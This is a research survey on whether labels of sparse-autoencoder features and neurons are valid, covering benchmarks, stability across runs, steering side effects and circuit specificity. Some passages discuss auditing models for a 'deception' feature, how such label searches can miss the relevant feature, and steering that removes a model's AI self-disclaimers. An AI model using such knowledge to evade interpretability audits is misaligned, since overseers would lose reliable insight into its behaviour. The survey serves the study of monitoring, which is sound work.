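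The fullest applications of the multitrait-multimethod design are to tests of language models. Desai and colleagues collected scores for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that were usable. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested what predicts whether two benchmarks rank models alike. Sharing a score format was a stronger predictor (a coefficient of 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). When they defined format only by whether a benchmark uses a language model as judge, its coefficient rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer helped predict similar rankings. Language-model judges also score nearly all feature descriptions, which is a reason to expect sizeable method variance in those scores too, though nobody has measured it.

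They also devised a test that would transfer directly to feature descriptions. BBQ is a benchmark of social bias, but the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A researcher could similarly test whether a description belongs with a different group of features than the one it came from.

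Low correlations between different traits are evidence that methods distinguish those traits only if measurements of the same trait correlate well across methods. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two ways of inferring psychological traits from text. The same trait correlated only 0.06 on average across the two, and different traits correlated about as weakly. The paper interprets the low correlations between different traits as a sign that neither method confuses them, but random scores would also correlate weakly.

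*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) arranges nine measures of model behaviour by trait and method, but pairs each method with only one trait. For instance, it uses paraphrasing only to measure instability. Unless the same method is applied to at least two traits, we can't tell what the method itself contributes to the scores.

### Features that change between training runs

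A second SAE, trained on the same model from a different random start, may not contain the feature under study. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, measure this by pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one so that their decoder directions match as well as possible:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac1n\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{b}_j|}{\|\mathbf{a}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{b}_j\|},$$

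where $M$ is a pairing of the $n$ features in each dictionary. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of active features per token, trained on Pythia-160M, the average was about 0.80. Rare features did worse. The rarest matched pairs averaged 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96.

Descriptions follow the same trend. A language model rated how similar the descriptions of matched features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 (83% of the total) averaged 8.3, and those with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the difference is large.

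The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a close match in the 500-million-token SAE was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Automatic description scores did not improve steadily over this range, so a good score doesn't show that a feature is stable. In one moderately aligned pair of features from different runs, one was described as being about medical topics and the other about mathematics and code.

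Mechanistic Validity concludes that low agreement between runs sets an upper limit on validity. This is true of claims about the model, but not of the claim that a description fits this particular feature, because anyone can record the feature's activations again exactly. Suppose a description scores 0.62 and its feature correlates 0.70 with the counterpart in another run. For a claim about the feature, the score needs no correction. For a claim about whatever both runs have found, the corrected value is $0.62/\sqrt{0.70}\approx0.74$, if the differences between runs are just noise.

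Features may not be stable between training runs. In Song and colleagues' simulations, dictionaries with 160 features for 80 true causes matched the truth closely (0.95) but matched each other less well (0.77), because each run could produce any of several acceptable versions of the same feature. Gerasimov and others, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that unstable features cluster in small groups of directions that recur between runs. For such features, the group may be a better trait to study than the individual feature. Even a feature that recurs in every run can have the wrong description, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

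### Cost in a large dictionary

Scoring 30 descriptions on 3,000 passages takes 90,000 predictions from each scorer. Scoring a dictionary of 131,000 features on the same passages would take 393 million, and the study would also need more passages, since each feature needs some that activate it.

Recording more features takes almost no extra compute, so a researcher can instead sample 200 descriptions, make 600,000 predictions from them, and correlate each description's predictions with the activations of every feature that fires often enough on the passages. This would find neighbours that nobody thought to include.

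The search for rival features would also find false rivals. The highest of 131,000 chance correlations over 3,000 passages would be around 0.09 for normally distributed values, and sparse activations can produce much higher correlations when two or three strong passages happen to coincide. The search should therefore use one half of the documents, and the comparison between the description's own feature and its rivals should use the other half.

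## What people infer from feature labels, and tests of a feature's effects

A cross-prediction table shows whether a description fits its own feature best, but people who use labels usually want to conclude more than that. Suppose an auditor finds a feature with the label "deception" in a model's dictionary. The label invites four inferences:

| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model represents deception | The feature's activity tracks deception on new texts, and not just related things such as fiction or sarcasm |
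| This feature is the one that represents it | The label fits this feature better than it fits others in the dictionary |
| Changing the feature changes only deceptive behaviour | Interventions on the feature, with measurements of other behaviours too |
| If the feature is silent, there is no deception | The feature fires on nearly all deceptive texts, of every relevant kind |

If ten features fit the label "deception", the model still represents deception. But switching one of them off may have little effect while the other nine stay active, and the others may fire on deceptive text when that one doesn't. Even a feature with a unique label can miss examples, because a more specialised feature may fire in its place. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against inferring from an inactive feature that the information is absent.

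### The 2023 test of GPT-2 neurons

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For the firing test, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a corpus for text that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the description.

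On average, 64% of the inputs that fit a description activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the activating inputs fit the description (recall). The mean F1 score was 0.56. One neuron with the description "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

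Even if a neuron fires only on texts that contain a concept, the concept may be present when the neuron doesn't fire. Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts contain the concept, and the neuron fires on 64 of them and on no other texts. Of the 936 texts on which it doesn't fire, 36 contain the concept. Knowing that the neuron didn't fire on a text therefore lowers the probability that the concept is present from 10% to about 4%, which is useful evidence but doesn't rule the concept out.

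As a control, Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with random neurons from the same layer. F1 fell to zero, so the descriptions were related to their own neurons. The advantage over random neurons shrank when a trained probe could combine several neurons. A probe using 16 neurons whose descriptions resembled the target description had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons. At that size, the descriptions hardly helped to find neurons that carried the concept.

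To test the effects, the researchers gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, replacing the activations of 1% to 100% of a layer's neurons.

Neurons chosen by their descriptions changed the answers about as often as random neurons did, except for numbers, where they changed them somewhat more often. Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept changed the answers far more often than either group. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons affected the answers. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron could change the answer,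 so part of the failure may come from using neurons as the unit of study.

### Inputs and effects can differ

SAE features are a better unit in this respect, but their descriptions usually still come from activating text. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives an example of what such descriptions can miss. One feature fires mainly on text about business and financial competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Both descriptions are right, and together they suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" and "bidding war".

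Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe effects. One multiplies the feature's direction $\mathbf{v}_f$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token:

$$\mathbf{w}=W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f).$$

An explainer then writes a description from the tokens with the highest and lowest values in $\mathbf{w}$. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random prompts and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

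To test a description, they had the model write text with the feature amplified, then with each of two random features amplified instead. A language-model judge picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For features from Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the judge succeeded with 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating text and 56.5% of those based on $\mathbf{w}$. Descriptions of activating text did better on a test of inputs, and combining both kinds of evidence generally worked best on both tests. Because it compares the feature with random ones, this is a simple discriminant test of effects, but it wouldn't separate two features that both promote "war".

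How closely a feature's effects match the inputs that activate it depends partly on the layer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

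In Gemma 2, features with high input scores were mostly in the early layers, features with high output scores were mostly in the late layers, and few features scored highly on both. A layer-8 feature that fired on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent sentences about hair.

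Steering, which changes a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations, worked better when features were selected by output score. In Gemma 2 9B, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Description scores are a weaker guide. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.30 between their description scores and steering scores. If no scores are tied, the two measures agree on which SAE is better for about 65% of pairs. The correlation fell to about zero when the researchers steered with the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions. The paper compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how well a single feature's description score predicts its effect.

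### A table of intended and unintended effects

Testing discriminant validity for interventions requires a second table, in which $E_{ij}$ is the change in behaviour $j$ when a researcher changes feature $i$. The diagonal holds the intended effects, such as the change in deceptive answers after amplifying the "deception" feature, and the other entries hold the unintended ones. If a label names a feature's effect, the feature should affect that behaviour more than it affects other behaviours (its row) and more than other features affect that behaviour (its column). Comparing entries in a row requires a common scale for the behaviours, and comparing entries in a column requires changing the features by comparable amounts.

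Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports a table of this kind for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 29 features, 11 types of social bias and two tests of general ability. Varying the steering strength from −5 to 5 left general ability mostly intact. Over this range, the "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" feature raised anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points and anti-immigration answers by 21.6. The immigration feature raised anti-immigration answers by 3.9. For these two behaviours, the pro-life feature passes the row comparison (50 against 21.6), but the immigration feature fails the column comparison (3.9 against 21.6).

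The pro-life feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration, so its activations did not indicate this effect. A "gender bias awareness" feature likewise raised the scores for gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%.

Side effects don't always count against a feature. People's opinions on abortion and immigration tend to go together, and a model trained on their writing may have learned the connection. In preliminary experiments, Anthropic found that changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering, which suggests that some of these side effects come from how the model links the two topics.

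*RAVEL* (2024) is a benchmark for separating intended from unintended effects, and *SAEBench* (2025) applies it to SAE features. The tester trains a mask that selects which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give the city's language as French. The Cause score measures the intended change, and the Isolation score measures whether other attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two, so an intervention that does nothing could score 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, and 0.5 overall.

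Single-number summaries can also be unreliable. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that summarizes exactly this kind of table. To compute it, researchers switch off the features for class $i$, measure the accuracy of a probe for each class $j$, and compare the intended probe's drop in accuracy with the drops for the other probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when 500 features were switched off, this score got worse as SAEs trained for longer. With 50 features, its standard deviation across repeated runs was 23% of its mean, while the combined RAVEL score varied by only 0.2%. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table along with any summary.

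### Strength, groups and random directions

An entry in the table also depends on how strongly the researcher changes the feature. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B labeled "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Moderately amplifying the feature replaced the disclaimers with the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At the highest strength, the disclaimers disappeared. A test at a single strength would have missed this change of style.

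Testing features one at a time can also hide what they do. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to go with it, and suggests that other features can carry the same concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found something similar with three features labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three made the model fill its sentences with placeholders. None of the labels suggests that recipes depend on these features.

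The damage depended on the direction in which the intervention moved the activations, as well as how far. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs after joint suppression, but in only 6 of 2,400 when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations equally. An intervention table should therefore include rows for groups of similar features and for random directions.

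### Are circuits specific to their tasks?

Circuit studies usually remove a circuit and check whether the model gets worse at the task. This gives only the diagonal of the table. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, filled in the rest for six tasks and five models. They built each task's circuit from the parts that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples, then removed it and measured accuracy on every task. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

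$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B\ne A}\Delta_A^B,$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit does as much damage as removing the task's own.

They used two methods of ranking parts, EAP-IG and RelP. The table also gives the share of a typical example's circuit that the whole task's circuit contains:

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Specificity gap (points) | Share in the task's circuit |
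|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 88.6% |
| | RelP | 5.4 | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 26.8 | 4.5% |

For most tasks, removing a circuit made of large components did more damage than removing random components of the same kinds, so the circuit would have passed the usual test. But its components mattered about as much for other tasks. Circuits made of neurons were much more task-specific but changed from one example to the next.

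SAE features resembled neurons in the one model Li and Subramani checked, Gemma 2 2B. The specificity gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons, and the feature circuits were only slightly more consistent than the neuron circuits. Groups of features can therefore have effects specific to a task, but a feature labeled in the circuit diagram for one prompt may play no part in another prompt of the same task.

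### Do discovery scores predict effects?

Testing every feature by intervention takes a lot of computation, so researchers often look first for features whose activity correlates with a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why the resulting scores needn't predict the effect of changing a feature. Suppose two numbers in a model's activations are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect. Running the model on ordinary text can't show which number the output depends on, because the two never differ.

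They prove a general version of the result. If an intervention moves the activations, on average, in a direction that the observed texts never vary along, then the observations are compatible with a first-order effect of any size and either sign. (The proof assumes a broad class of possible output functions.) Researchers who have the model itself can get around this by computing its gradient, which shows how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. If $H$ stands for the activations, $\Delta(H)$ for the change made to them and $F$ for the output, the predicted effect is

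$$\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top\nabla F(H)\right].$$

Guo and colleagues switched off single features in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Among the cases with some effect, gradients correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall 91–97% of the time, compared with 17–35% for probes. Probes did worse than chance partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the final token of the prompt, and many features were active only on earlier tokens. Gradient predictions failed for most features when the researchers steered at five times the feature's maximum activation.

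*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a smaller gap in how a model judges statements true or false. Switching off features that ranked highly for both a probe and the model's output changed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were switched off. Switching off features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%. The probe's ranking was informative, but it also included features with little influence on the answer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the strongest statistical association are not the best set for steering.

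These scores measure how a feature relates to a behaviour, not how well a description fits the feature. But a description written from activating text relies on the same kind of evidence, so it also can't establish what changing the feature will do.

### What survives in Anthropic's bias study

Anthropic used automatic labels to choose its 29 features from millions. Suppose the immigration feature's label fits 20 other features equally well. It would still be true that steering this feature raised anti-immigration answers by 3.9 points, because the researchers changed one particular feature, whatever its label. The finding that the pro-life feature had a larger effect would also still hold.

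The evidence does not support the more surprising conclusion, that a feature about abortion affects views on immigration more than the model's own immigration feature does. One of the other 20 candidates, or all of them together, might raise anti-immigration answers by 30 points. To support the conclusion, the researchers would have to steer the other candidates, both individually and as a group.

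Anthropic also concluded that the contexts in which a feature fires don't always predict its effects. This conclusion depends on the feature's label being accurate, though not on it being unique to that feature. If the "gender bias awareness" feature actually fired on discussions of all kinds of prejudice, its effect on age bias would be much less surprising. Anthropic acknowledges that its labels may not be entirely accurate.

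The most practical result is that amplifying the features labeled "neutrality and impartiality" and "multiple perspectives" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of one benchmark. Someone who wants to reduce those scores can use the two features even if their labels are wrong. The accuracy of the labels matters if that person wants to know why the scores fell, or whether the effect would extend to a kind of bias that nobody measured.

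### Labels as working hypotheses

A researcher might reply that nobody takes labels as final. Guo and colleagues consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates, and Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour. On this view, a label that fits several features requires only a little extra testing.

The reply holds when a later test can expose a bad label without relying on that label. In Marks and colleagues' work on biographies, for example, the classifier might not have become better at identifying professions if they had misread the features they switched off.

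Karvonen and colleagues automated this procedure, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge which features were relevant. They also scored the SAEs without Claude's judgments, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81. Much of the result therefore came from measuring the features' influence rather than from interpreting them.

The reply fails if nobody runs the later test, or if a paper treats a good score as proof of a cause. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five used a measure such as faithfulness or monosemanticity as support for a causal claim without discussing those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so these counts don't show how common the problem is. They also report finding no such section in a larger set of 30 papers, but their coders saw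 only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are unlikely to reveal one.

Even careful testing can't correct every labelling error, because people often use labels to choose which features to test. An auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" can test every result and discard those that don't respond to deception. But if the feature that matters is labelled "business correspondence", the search will miss it, and testing the results won't reveal the omission.
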